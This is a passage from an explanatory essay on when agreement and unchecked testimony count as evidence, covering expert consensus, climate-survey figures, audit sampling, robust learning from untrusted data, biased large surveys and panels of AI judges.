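Some philosophers draw a much gloomier conclusion from the history of science. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, such as the theories that heat is a fluid and that light travels through an invisible ether. Such examples are the basis for the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's successful theories are probably false too because so many past ones were.

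Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose all true theories and one in ten false theories are successful. In an early period with 900 false theories and 100 true ones, 90 of the 190 successful theories are false, or 47%. If a later period has 500 of each, only 50 of its 550 successful theories are false, or 9%. Success is equally good evidence of truth in both periods, yet historians of the first could list 90 successful theories that were false.

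*How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (Fahrbach, 2011) argues that Laudan's sample is also too old. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of it took place in the last 60 years, yet most of Laudan's examples come from the nineteenth century or earlier. Fahrbach says the best theories have hardly changed during the period in which scientists did most of the testing.

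This argument would be strong if the extra work consisted of independent tests. But a thousand laboratories that assume the same theory may all miss the same alternative, just as a thousand newspapers can repeat one traveller's account. Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this is the usual pattern, and that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own. Recent theories have also had less time to fail. Geologists were still rejecting continental drift in the 1950s, after their own view had looked stable for nearly forty years.

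Other critics reply that much of a rejected theory often survives. Augustin Fresnel's equations for light in the ether still work, though physicists no longer believe in the ether. The induction is also more convincing for theories about things nobody can observe than for facts that have become easy to check. Biologists believed for more than thirty years that humans have 48 chromosomes, but their mistake is a poor reason to doubt the current count of 46, because laboratories now routinely separate and count chromosomes.

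## When is expert consensus good evidence for an outsider?

Few people have counted human chromosomes, so most of us believe there are 46 because biologists agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how such an outsider, whom he calls a novice, could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Another expert could judge them by their answers, but a novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on.

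Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge between two experts. One is how they argue with each other. Most of what they say will be too technical for the novice to check, but one may answer every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This suggests that the first knows more, although a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

The novice can also count how many other experts take each side, or look at the two experts' credentials. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts accept. Both kinds of evidence are weak if the people who agree have all followed the same leader.

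An outsider can also check whether experts have an interest in the conclusion. Goldman cites a comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those with company sponsors did. Checking interests helps when only one of two experts has something to gain. If a whole field shares a bias, comparing its members won't reveal it.

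Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that novices don't, and can vouch for other experts. But a juror can't look up how often the expert witnesses have been right, and many expert claims never become this easy to check. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices who try to judge between experts end up with better-justified beliefs.

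### The guru and the followers

Goldman's argument about numbers concerns a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If a guru and one follower both affirm a claim, then

likelihood ratio = [P(guru affirms | true) / P(guru affirms | false)] × [P(follower agrees | true) / P(follower agrees | false)]

where the probabilities for the follower assume that the guru has already affirmed the claim. A blind follower is certain to agree either way, so the second fraction is 1/1 and the follower adds nothing. The fraction would also be 1 for someone who agreed with the guru only 40% of the time, as long as it was 40% whether the guru was right or wrong.

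Suppose the guru affirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A critical follower accepts 95% of the true claims the guru affirms and 70% of the false ones, after noticing a mistake in the other 30%. The table starts from even odds that a claim is true.

| Who affirms the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The guru | 4 | 80% |
| The guru and any number of blind followers | 4 | 80% |
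| The guru and one critical follower | 5.4 | 84% |
| The guru and an equally good independent expert | 16 | 94% |

Five critical followers who look for mistakes separately would add slightly more evidence than one independent expert. If they all used the same checklist and so noticed the same mistakes, the five together would add no more than one of them alone.

A minority can therefore have the better case. If the guru and ten blind followers affirm a claim and two independent experts of the same quality deny it, the odds are 4 to 16, so the claim is 20% likely. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may assume that they don't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from the same third person.

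### Choosing whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion can add evidence even when it depends on someone else's. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this point with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. People who know nothing about the weather may still be good judges of forecasters, so their choice to follow a particular forecaster is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

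Suppose half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time and the other half are only guessing. If a forecaster I know nothing about predicts frost, and I would otherwise give frost a 50% chance, its probability rises to 70%. If I then learn that my neighbour believes the forecast, and that he never looks at the sky but trusts 80% of the good forecasters and only 20% of the guessers, the probability rises to 82%. Learning that more neighbours believe it would raise the probability further if they judge forecasters separately, but never above 90%, because their trust is only evidence that this forecaster is one of the good ones.

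Coady and Goldman disagree less than they seem to. This neighbour agrees with forecasters 59% of the time when they are right and 30% when they are wrong, so Goldman's formula gives the neighbour's opinion some weight. Goldman also said that partial independence is enough. Coady shows that this independence can come from judging people as well as claims.

Coady has defended rumours on similar grounds. According to a review of his later book, *What to Believe Now*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that people who pass on rumours often know something about the subject and may keep quiet about an implausible story to protect their credibility. The reviewer replies that this depends on why people are spreading the rumour, since they can repeat an interesting story for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is true.

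In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further, arguing that a belief can rest entirely on another expert's word and still add evidence, if the believer has considered whether that expert is reliable, watched for contrary evidence and compared the claim with what they already know. In an example Alves and Posselt adapt from her, two food analysts test a pizza and disagree about whether it contained gluten, and a colleague who wasn't there believes one of them. Lackey would count the colleague's opinion as further evidence because the colleague would have objected to a claim that made no sense. In her view, someone who repeats whatever a particular analyst says isn't thinking like an expert, so such cases don't show that experts who rely on others add no evidence.

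In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is perfectly competent. Millions of people tell male chicks from female ones by how they strut, and one person, Dawn, does it by how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn calls a chick female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely. Without Dawn's judgment, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chick is male, whether one person or a million judged it by its strut.

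Barnett concludes that agreement adds evidence only to the extent that nobody could have predicted it. This also explains what Lackey gets right. I learn something about the analyst when I find out that the colleague trusts them, but once I know this, the colleague's agreement about the pizza adds nothing more.

### Experts who share evidence

Experts who don't influence one another can still make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) analyses such cases by mapping what causes what. Suppose several doctors read the same pregnancy test, which has given a rare false negative. The pregnancy affects the test, and the test affects the doctors' opinions. Given that result, their errors in reading it may well be independent, so a large majority will almost certainly read the test correctly and wrongly conclude that the patient isn't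 pregnant. Experts who rely on the same evidence can at best converge on what that evidence supports.

When we ask whether experts are independent, we also have to ask which common causes they are independent of. For example, having several experts read the same data separately protects against misreading but not against bad data.

Adding experts can make a group less accurate, even if the evidence is usually sound. Suppose the evidence is sound on 60% of questions, and each expert answers those correctly 95% of the time. On the other 40% it is slightly misleading, and each expert is right 45% of the time. A single expert is then right 75% of the time overall, but the majority of a very large group is right only 60% of the time, because it is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the claim "larger groups are wiser" can fail in this way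 when the evidence helps and misleads to different degrees, a failure that Condorcet's theorem does not predict.

### Four tests of a consensus

An outsider wants to know whether experts agree because they know something. The philosophers Boaz Miller (*When is consensus knowledge based?*, 2013), Elizabeth Anderson (*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, 2011) and Peter Vickers (*Identifying Future-Proof Science*, 2022) have proposed tests for this, as has the historian Naomi Oreskes (*Why Trust Science?*, 2019).

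| Test | When to trust a consensus |
|---|---|
| Miller | The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, several kinds of evidence seem to agree, and the group is socially diverse |
| Anderson | The people who agree have the relevant expertise, are honest and respond properly to criticism |
| Oreskes | A diverse community has examined the claim critically, through peer review and open argument |
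| Vickers | At least 95% of the relevant scientists would state the claim as a fact, and their community is large, international and diverse |

Miller's conditions are meant to rule out other explanations for the agreement. If the experts share standards and meanings, their agreement is real. Several kinds of evidence are unlikely to support the same false claim by luck, and people from different backgrounds are less likely to share an interest or a prejudice. But social diversity helps only if it brings different evidence or different criticisms. For example, if judging chickens by their strut is 90% reliable, a million people from every country who all used that method would still be only 90% reliable.

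Anderson wrote for people with an ordinary education and access to the web. She ranks expertise from laypeople up to the leading researchers in the field, and lists warning signs such as conflicts of interest, misrepresenting opponents, avoiding peer review and repeating claims after others have refuted them. The Reuters Institute (2026) includes her criteria in a paper for journalists, in a chapter on whom to trust. The criteria help readers spot unqualified or dishonest experts, but don't help much when good experts use a bad method. The cardiologists who judged drugs by their effect on the heartbeat, for example, would probably have met her criteria.

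Oreskes puts more weight on how a community reached agreement. In 1873 the American doctor Edward Clarke argued that higher education would damage women's reproductive health. The physician Mary Putnam Jacobi collected evidence against this, but few women held positions in medicine from which they could criticise Clarke's theory. Someone applying Oreskes's test would have found a weakness in the theory that they would have missed by counting the doctors who agreed with it. But the test is hard for an outsider to apply, because it requires finding out whether critics had a real chance to be heard.

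Vickers's test is the easiest to apply because it includes a number. He argues that no scientific claim that met it has later proved false. American geologists' rejection of continental drift, for example, fails the test because opinion abroad was more divided. The belief that humans have 48 chromosomes is a harder case, since nearly every biologist in 1950 would probably have stated it as fact. One could reply that only a small group had counted them, but then a community's size has to mean how many people have tested the claim, which is much harder to find out than how many accept it.

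Measuring agreement is also difficult. In 2023 Vickers and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) answered, which is good for a survey, but whether agreement reaches a 95% threshold could depend on how the other two-thirds would have answered.

### When disagreement helps

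Finnur Dellsén argued in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that disagreement among experts on some questions is a reason to trust their consensus on others. Experts who argue openly about some questions probably aren't agreeing on the rest out of mere conformity.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a field is conformist and would endorse a claim whether or not it was true. If the field is not conformist, its members would all agree on the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. Starting from even odds, their agreement makes the claim 76% likely. If they also disagree publicly about a different question, and we assume members of a conformist field never would, the probability rises to 97%.

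Open disagreement in a field is a weaker reason to trust its consensus if the field tolerates dissent on minor questions but punishes it on the one that matters. The disagreement must also be sincere, and an industry can pay people to feign it.

In a 2020 paper, Dellsén also tried to prove that agreement is more reliable when experts think for themselves. The proof assumes that independent-minded experts are as likely as conformists to agree on a true claim. But conformists agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. Suppose independent-minded experts all agree on 50% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. If conformists agree on 50% of true claims and 15% of false ones, their ratio is only 3.3. But if they agree on 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones, their ratio is 12, and their agreement is the better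 evidence. Thinking for oneself is still valuable when experts have different knowledge, because someone who just accepts a colleague's view won't raise objections that only they would have thought of.

Kevin Zollman's computer models suggest that scientists can communicate too much. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), scientists choose between two treatments, test whichever they currently think is better and share the results. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early trials can persuade the whole group to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly and someone will probably keep testing the better treatment. The group takes longer to agree but is right more often. Zollman later cited Eddy Palmer's failure to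 find stomach bacteria as a real case in which one influential result discouraged further research.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that this advantage appears only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, the studies are small and the treatments are almost equally good. So an outsider has more reason to distrust a quick consensus when it is based on a few small studies than when it is based on many large ones.

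### Agreement about climate change

The best-known figure for agreement on climate change, 97%, comes mainly from a study by John Cook and colleagues (2013). Volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers published from 1991 to 2011 and recorded whether each endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming.

| What the abstract did | Number of abstracts |
|---|---|
| Endorsed it and said humans cause most of the warming | 64 |
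| Endorsed it without saying how much | 922 |
| Implied it | 2,910 |
| Took no position | 7,930 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 40 |
| Rejected it or implied that it was false | 78 |

The 97% is the share of endorsements among the 4,014 abstracts that took a position or expressed uncertainty. Critics objected that two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, and that very few said humans cause most of the warming. The first objection isn't strong, because abstracts seldom repeat what their readers already accept. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own full papers, and found 97% agreement among the papers that took a position. The second objection is fair but limited. The abstracts show overwhelming agreement that humans contribute to warming, but most don't address how much. The economist Richard Tol argued that the volunteers had made many errors, and Cook and colleagues disputed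 his calculations. Tol nevertheless accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

Goldman's argument raises a different problem. Three-quarters of the endorsements were only implied, and many came from papers about the effects of warming or ways to limit it. An ecologist who studies how frogs respond to heat usually relies on climate scientists to identify the cause of the warming. The ecologist's paper is good evidence that a consensus exists, but adds little evidence that the consensus is correct.

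Surveys of scientists avoid some of these problems, but the result depends on which scientists are included. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009) found that 82% of 3,146 Earth scientists thought human activity was a significant cause of warming. Among climatologists who mostly published on climate change, the figure was 97%, but that group had only 77 people, 75 of whom agreed. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) asked a stricter question, whether humans are causing most of the warming. Of 2,780 Earth scientists, 91% said yes. So did 98.7% of the 153 confirmed climate experts among them, and all of the experts with at least 20 recent papers on the subject. Vickers's threshold therefore falls between the level of agreement among Earth scientists in general and the level among climate experts.

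Counting only the most published experts is reasonable if publishing reflects knowledge, but it would be circular if journals rejected papers for doubting the consensus. Widening the group too far is also a mistake. Columbia Journalism Review describes a survey in which only 24% of 121 television meteorologists thought humans had caused most of the recent warming, at a time when more than eight in ten climate researchers were convinced of it. Meteorologists can forecast tomorrow's weather without knowing what changes the climate over decades.

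Other evidence makes it unlikely that climate scientists would agree if they were wrong. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. The carbon in the added carbon dioxide has the chemical signature of fossil fuels. Miller asks for separate lines of evidence like these, and each counts against a different rival explanation.

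People with reasons to object have also looked for mistakes. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and reanalysed them, partly with money from a foundation linked to the oil business. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely responsible. Governments, including those of oil exporters, approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line.

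Climate scientists also have a track record that a novice can check. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. That number rose to 14 when the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate.

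Climate scientists still disagree about how much warming to expect. In 2021 the United Nations panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C. By Dellsén's argument, this open disagreement makes their agreement about the cause of warming more convincing. But the 97% figure covers only the cause, so quoting it doesn't show that scientists agree on a particular forecast or policy.

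## How much checked evidence is enough?

Hausfather and colleagues carried out a small audit when they compared 17 old climate projections with the warming that followed. The field has thousands of papers, but its size barely affects whether 17 checks are enough. That depends much more on how differently a sound field and an unsound one would perform on each check.

Suppose a consensus covers a large number of claims. If it is sound, 95% of them are true, and if it is corrupted, only 60% are. The odds start at 99 to 1 that it is sound. An auditor picks claims at random and uses non-testimonial evidence to establish whether each is true, which turns the claim into an anchor. By Bayes' rule, each anchor multiplies the odds of corruption by

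0.40/0.05 = 8, if the claim is false

0.60/0.95 = 0.63, if the claim is true

To get from 1:99 to 20:1 in favour of corruption, the odds have to grow by a factor of 99 × 20, or 1,980. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. In a corrupted consensus 40% of the claims are false, so the average check adds

0.4 × ln 8 + 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.95) = 0.556

Since ln 1,980 is 7.59, the audit needs about 7.59/0.556 checks, or 14.

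That figure is an average, and 14 checks are enough only about half the time, while 33 are enough about 95% of the time. The auditor would rarely judge a sound consensus corrupt. Even if the checks continued indefinitely, the odds of corruption would reach 20:1 in at most one sound case in 1,980.

| Starting odds that the consensus is sound | Share of claims true if corrupted | Average checks needed |
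|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | 60% | 14 |
| 9,999:1 | 60% | 22 |
| 99:1 | 80% | 54 |
| 99:1 | 90% | 370 |

An auditor who starts with a hundred times more trust in the consensus needs only eight more checks. Subtle corruption takes many more checks to find. The number of checks needed is the same for a thousand claims as for a billion, because the calculation doesn't use the total number of claims.

### Claims that nobody can check

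The calculation works only if the checked claims are a fair sample of the unchecked ones. An audit can't detect a source that is honest only where someone can check it. The checkable claims are 95% true whether the source is sound or corrupted, so each check has a likelihood ratio of 1.

An auditor who overlooks this will be more misled than if they had checked nothing. Thirty checks of such a source would typically find one or two errors, and the formula would then raise the odds that the source is sound from 99:1 to about 2,000,000:1.

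Auditors can partly protect themselves by choosing the sample after the sources have committed to their claims, and by including claims that are hard to check. But they can't sample claims that nobody can check. If those make up 40% of the total and 95% of the rest are true, the overall share of true claims could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

### When most of the data may be false

An audit accepts or rejects a consensus as a whole, but the reports may include a truthful minority worth recovering. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied data in which only a fraction α of the points are honest, meaning that they come from the distribution of interest. They assumed nothing about the other points, which an opponent may have chosen after seeing the honest ones. The goal is to estimate a feature of the honest distribution, such as its average.

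If half the data are honest, an opponent can make the other half a shifted copy of them, and the learner can't tell from the data which half is real. But the learner can still report both averages. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can produce at most m candidate answers, at least one of them within a stated error of the truth. In their semi-verified model, the learner also has a few points known to come from the honest distribution and uses them to choose among the candidates.

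The list can be short because each candidate needs support from a fraction α of the data, and candidates that are far apart can't share much support. If at least half of each candidate's support belongs to it alone, L candidates need at least αL/2 of the data, so there are at most 2/α candidates. False points near the honest ones cause little error, and false points far away only add a candidate to the list.

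The number of trusted points needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each trusted point eliminates half of the candidates that remain, ten candidates need about four points and a thousand need about ten. Accuracy suffers more when honest data are scarce. For estimating an average, the guaranteed error is proportional to

σ × √(log(2/α)/α)

where σ limits how widely the honest points spread in any direction. Reducing the honest share from 10% to 1% makes this error about four times as large.

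The guarantee also requires the honest points to be independent draws from the distribution the learner wants to know about. Sincere people who share a misconception don't meet that condition. If the honest tenth of the emperor's subjects all believe the song, they will put the song's height on the list. Measuring the emperor could then show that all the candidates were wrong, but it couldn't pick out a correct one.

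Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found that the honest share can be tiny if each source answers several questions. In their model, reviewers each judge r yes-or-no items, chosen at random from a large collection. Good reviewers are wrong on each item with probability p, independently, and the others may collude. A learner can then get nearly all the items right with a fixed number of checked ones, however large the collection, if the share of good reviewers satisfies

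α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If each reviewer has ten items and good reviewers make no mistakes, more than one good reviewer in 1,024 is enough. If good reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to one in 357.

The case of two items shows why this works. Two items have four possible pairs of answers. If 30% of reviewers are good and never wrong, the true pair gets at least 30% of the responses. At least one of the four pairs gets 25% or less, so that pair must be false. Ruling out one pair of answers for every two items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions for the whole collection, and a few checks can choose among them. If only 25% of reviewers were good, the others could make all four pairs equally common, and the responses would contain no information.

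With n items and r judgements each, the method needs more than n^r reviewers. For a thousand items and ten judgements each, that is more than 10^30, so the result shows only what is possible in principle.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, give a method that needs far fewer answers. Suppose 20% of workers are always right. Any answer given by more than 80% of all workers must be correct, because some of the reliable workers gave it. When an answer has less support, the learner can ask a trusted source and drop the workers who were wrong, so malicious workers have to answer correctly or risk being dropped. The number of trusted answers doesn't grow with the number of items. If the reliable workers sometimes make mistakes, the proof requires their error rate to stay below α/16, where α is the share of workers who are reliable. In this example, that limit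 is 1.25%.

All these methods leave some error in the final answer. For averages, even the best candidate on a short list can miss by more than the typical spread of the honest data. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can contain a candidate within any chosen distance ε of the truth. They assume that the honest data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The list then needs about

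L = exp[C × log²(1/α)/ε²]

candidates, where C is a constant, and they proved that no method can do substantially better. The number of dimensions, meaning how many quantities each data point records, doesn't affect the length of the list.

The learner needs roughly (log L)/ε² trusted points to choose from this list. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples both log L and 1/ε², so it takes 16 times as many points. Averaging trusted points alone would take about d/ε² of them in d dimensions, so the untrusted data reduce the number of points that need checking when d is much larger than log L. But the efficient algorithm requires an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with L, and L is already very large when ε is small.

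### Control questions and verified patients

Companies that pay online workers to label data often mix in control questions, whose answers they already know, without telling the workers which ones they are. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many to use. In their basic model, a worker's answer is the true value plus the worker's own bias and a random error. If each worker answers ℓ questions, including k control questions, and the company uses only the control questions to estimate each worker's bias, the squared error of the results is proportional to

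(1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k)

The best number of control questions is close to the square root of the total number of questions each worker answers. If each worker answers 100 questions, the best number is 9. Using one control question or fifty would make the squared error about two-thirds larger, because one gives a poor estimate of a worker's bias and fifty leave too few answers to the real questions. When workers also differ in the size of their random errors, the best number rises to about 15.

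Companies can use fewer control questions if they also compare workers with one another. If one worker's price estimates run five dollars above another's on the same products, the comparison reveals the difference between their biases, but not whether both are too high. The best number of control questions per worker is then about the number of questions each worker answers divided by the square root of the number of real questions. With 100 questions per worker and 10,000 real questions, each worker needs one control question, which is just enough to detect an error that everyone shares.

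The saving depends on using the right model. Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers but analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias. The method that compares workers then needed almost half of each worker's questions to be control questions, and it still did worse than the simpler method. Real workers can be biased too. When 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household products, all of them tended to guess too low. The 386 people who predicted American football scores had no common bias, but some were much less consistent than others.

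Medical researchers can use a partial gold standard, which means verifying the diagnosis of only some patients. Albert and Dodd found that this design could protect estimates against wrong assumptions about how tests share errors. *Latent Class Analysis* presents this as an alternative for schistosomiasis, because researchers can't realistically give every patient ten or more tests.

The audit calculation can be used to estimate how many verified patients might be enough. One explanation of Hui and Walter's tuberculosis data is that the Mantoux test missed 3% of cases, and a rival explanation is that it missed 23%. If the rival were right, about ten patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis would, on average, move even odds to 20:1 in its favour. Another rival differed mainly in its false-alarm rate, 2.6% instead of 0.7%, and testing it would take about 200 people known to be healthy.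 The choice of patients also matters, because doctors who verify only those who test positive will never find the cases that the test missed.

### Choosing how to combine AI judges

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tried a small trusted set on panels of language models that judge which of two responses is better. The ten judges on their main panel had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They considered four ways of deciding which verdicts to keep: a plain majority, a three-quarters majority, a rule that discounts agreement between judges who tend to make the same mistakes, and a rule that ignores support from a group of judges with a known weakness.

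The best rule depended on which judges shared errors. In one experiment, researchers reversed up to 20% of the reference answers, choosing cases where the judges most influenced by response order already disagreed with the reference. Ignoring support from those judges made the retained verdicts 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than a three-quarters majority did. With 20% of the answers reversed, discounting correlated judges made them 3.3 points less accurate. Meanwhile, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so without the reference answers, the panel would have seemed to become more independent as its majority became less reliable.

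The researchers then trained a program to choose a rule from about 100 trusted answers. In the strictest test, the improvement was only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. On eight sets of factual questions, the program chose a plain majority vote every time. When it learned from some data sets and chose a rule for a different one, it gained 0.7 points in one case and lost 0.7 in another.

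There wasn't much to gain. In the main comparisons, someone who knew all the answers and always picked the best rule would have gained only 0.2 to 1.3 points. A hundred answers measure an accuracy of 93% with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so they are better suited to finding a serious failure than to choosing between rules that perform almost equally well. (Comparing the rules on the same items helps, but a hundred items is still not many.)

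Fewer trusted answers are enough when there is less for them to determine. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) used plentiful ratings from automated judges to learn a few dimensions along which AI models and prompts differ. They then used human ratings to estimate how much people care about each dimension. With as little as 10% of the human ratings, they could recover the rankings of models within categories of prompts. However, the learned dimensions would leave out anything people cared about that none of the automated judges' ratings reflected.

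### A large biased sample against a small fair one

When checking is expensive, it is tempting to collect a great deal of unchecked data instead. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, derived an exact formula for what this can achieve. If n people out of a population of N answer a question, then

error of the sample average = d × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, and d is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the sample includes that person. In a random sample, d is close to zero.

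Meng's example is the 2016 American election. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, say whether they will vote for Donald Trump. Trump's supporters are slightly less willing to answer, and 0.95% of them do, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The gap is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it is a tenth of the overall response rate. If Trump's true support is 50%, the sample shows 47.5%. A random sample of 400 people would typically miss by the same 2.5 points.

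In this example d is only −0.005. The usual formula omits d, so it gives the sample of 2.3 million a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points around the wrong figure. Meng warns that if we ignore d, more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

The size of an equally accurate random sample is roughly

[n/(N − n)]/d²

so what matters is the share of the population that the data cover. Meng began with the question of whether to trust a 1% survey or an administrative record covering 80% of the population. With a d of 0.005, covering 80% is as good as a random sample of 160,000. Biased data can therefore be very useful when little is missing. But *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate d from the sample alone, because it contains no answers from the people it left out.

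In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
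| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

Bradley and colleagues estimated that the weekly Facebook survey in April gave less information than ten random answers, even though d, the correlation between responding and being vaccinated, was only about 0.01. When about half the population is vaccinated, a random sample of nine people typically misses the true rate by 17 percentage points. The much smaller Axios-Ipsos survey recruited people by post and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. Its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

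Part of the Facebook survey's error came from who answered. People with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The Census survey adjusted for both education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high, so these adjustments missed at least one cause of the error.

The official counts could also be wrong, since states reported some doses late. Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming errors of 5% and 10% in the counts. Errors of that size are too small to explain a gap of 17 points.

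*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's formula doesn't account for survey errors other than biased sampling, and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The formula does give the total error whatever its cause, but it can't separate the error caused by people not answering from the error caused by wrong answers. The point about trends is reasonable in general, because a constant bias cancels when one week is subtracted from another. But the Facebook survey's bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also overstated how quickly vaccination was rising.

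### Combining the two

Combining a small fair sample with a large biased one might give better estimates than using either alone. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) studied this for medicine in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*. A randomised trial may have a few hundred patients, while hospital records may cover a million.

Suppose a trial of 400 patients measures a drug's effect with a standard error of 1 unit, while the records have a standard error of 0.02 but an unknown bias. Whether researchers should use the records depends on whether that bias could exceed the trial's standard error. If they knew the bias was at most 0.1, they could rely mostly on the records and reduce their typical error to about a tenth of the trial's. If the bias could be much larger than 1, they should use the trial alone.

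When researchers don't know the bias, they might estimate it by subtracting the trial's result from the records' result. But if they then correct the records by that amount, they just get the trial's result back:

records − (records − trial) = trial

Chen, Zhang and Ye instead correct only for the part of the difference that is too large to be chance. If the trial gives 5.0 and the records give 5.4, the gap is well within the trial's error, so the method applies no correction and relies mainly on the records. If the records give 12, the method removes most of the gap. They proved that this estimate is almost as accurate as one made knowing how large the bias could be, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the amount of data.

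They also proved that this isn't possible for the margin of error. The trial can measure the bias only to within about 1 unit, so it can't distinguish a bias of 0.1 from one of 0.8. An interval that is reliable in both cases can't be much narrower than the trial's own. The records may have made the estimate ten times more accurate, but the researchers can't know whether they did. To report a much narrower interval, they need a larger trial or a good reason from outside the data to believe the bias is small.

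### Counting error mechanisms

The amount of checked evidence needed depends mainly on how many separate mechanisms produce the errors and how strongly each one affects the claims. If a training corpus grows tenfold but contains the same propaganda and misconceptions in the same proportions, auditing it requires no more checked evidence than before. But a small new collection may need new checked evidence if its errors have a different cause.

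It also helps to know which claims each mechanism could affect. Suppose a consensus covers ten subjects equally, and one of them is corrupted in the way described at the start. Checking 14 claims in each subject, or 140 in all, would on average be enough to expose it. An auditor who drew claims from all ten subjects and counted only total errors would have to distinguish 91.5% accuracy from 95%, which takes about 700 checks.

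This rule fails when a mechanism affects very few claims. To have a 95% chance of finding one error from a mechanism that affects a share q of claims, an auditor needs about 3/q random checks, or 3,000 if it affects one claim in a thousand. In the extreme case, every error has its own cause, and the number of checks needed to find them all grows with the amount of text. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the reviewers' answers establish only that no set of ten items is entirely false. Up to nine items in the collection could then be false, and identifying them would require checking a number of items proportional to the collection's size.

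It also fails against an opponent who invents a new story each time someone disproves one. Even without an opponent, nobody can list all the mechanisms in advance. If 300 random checks find no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the claims are false, but the claim about the emperor's height could still be false.

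## Does recording claims as "someone said this" protect a world model?

Nobody can check every claim in a large body of text, so a system that learns from the text needs a way to handle unchecked claims. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, propose a design called Scientist AI, which would record each unchecked claim as something somebody said and separately estimate whether it is true.

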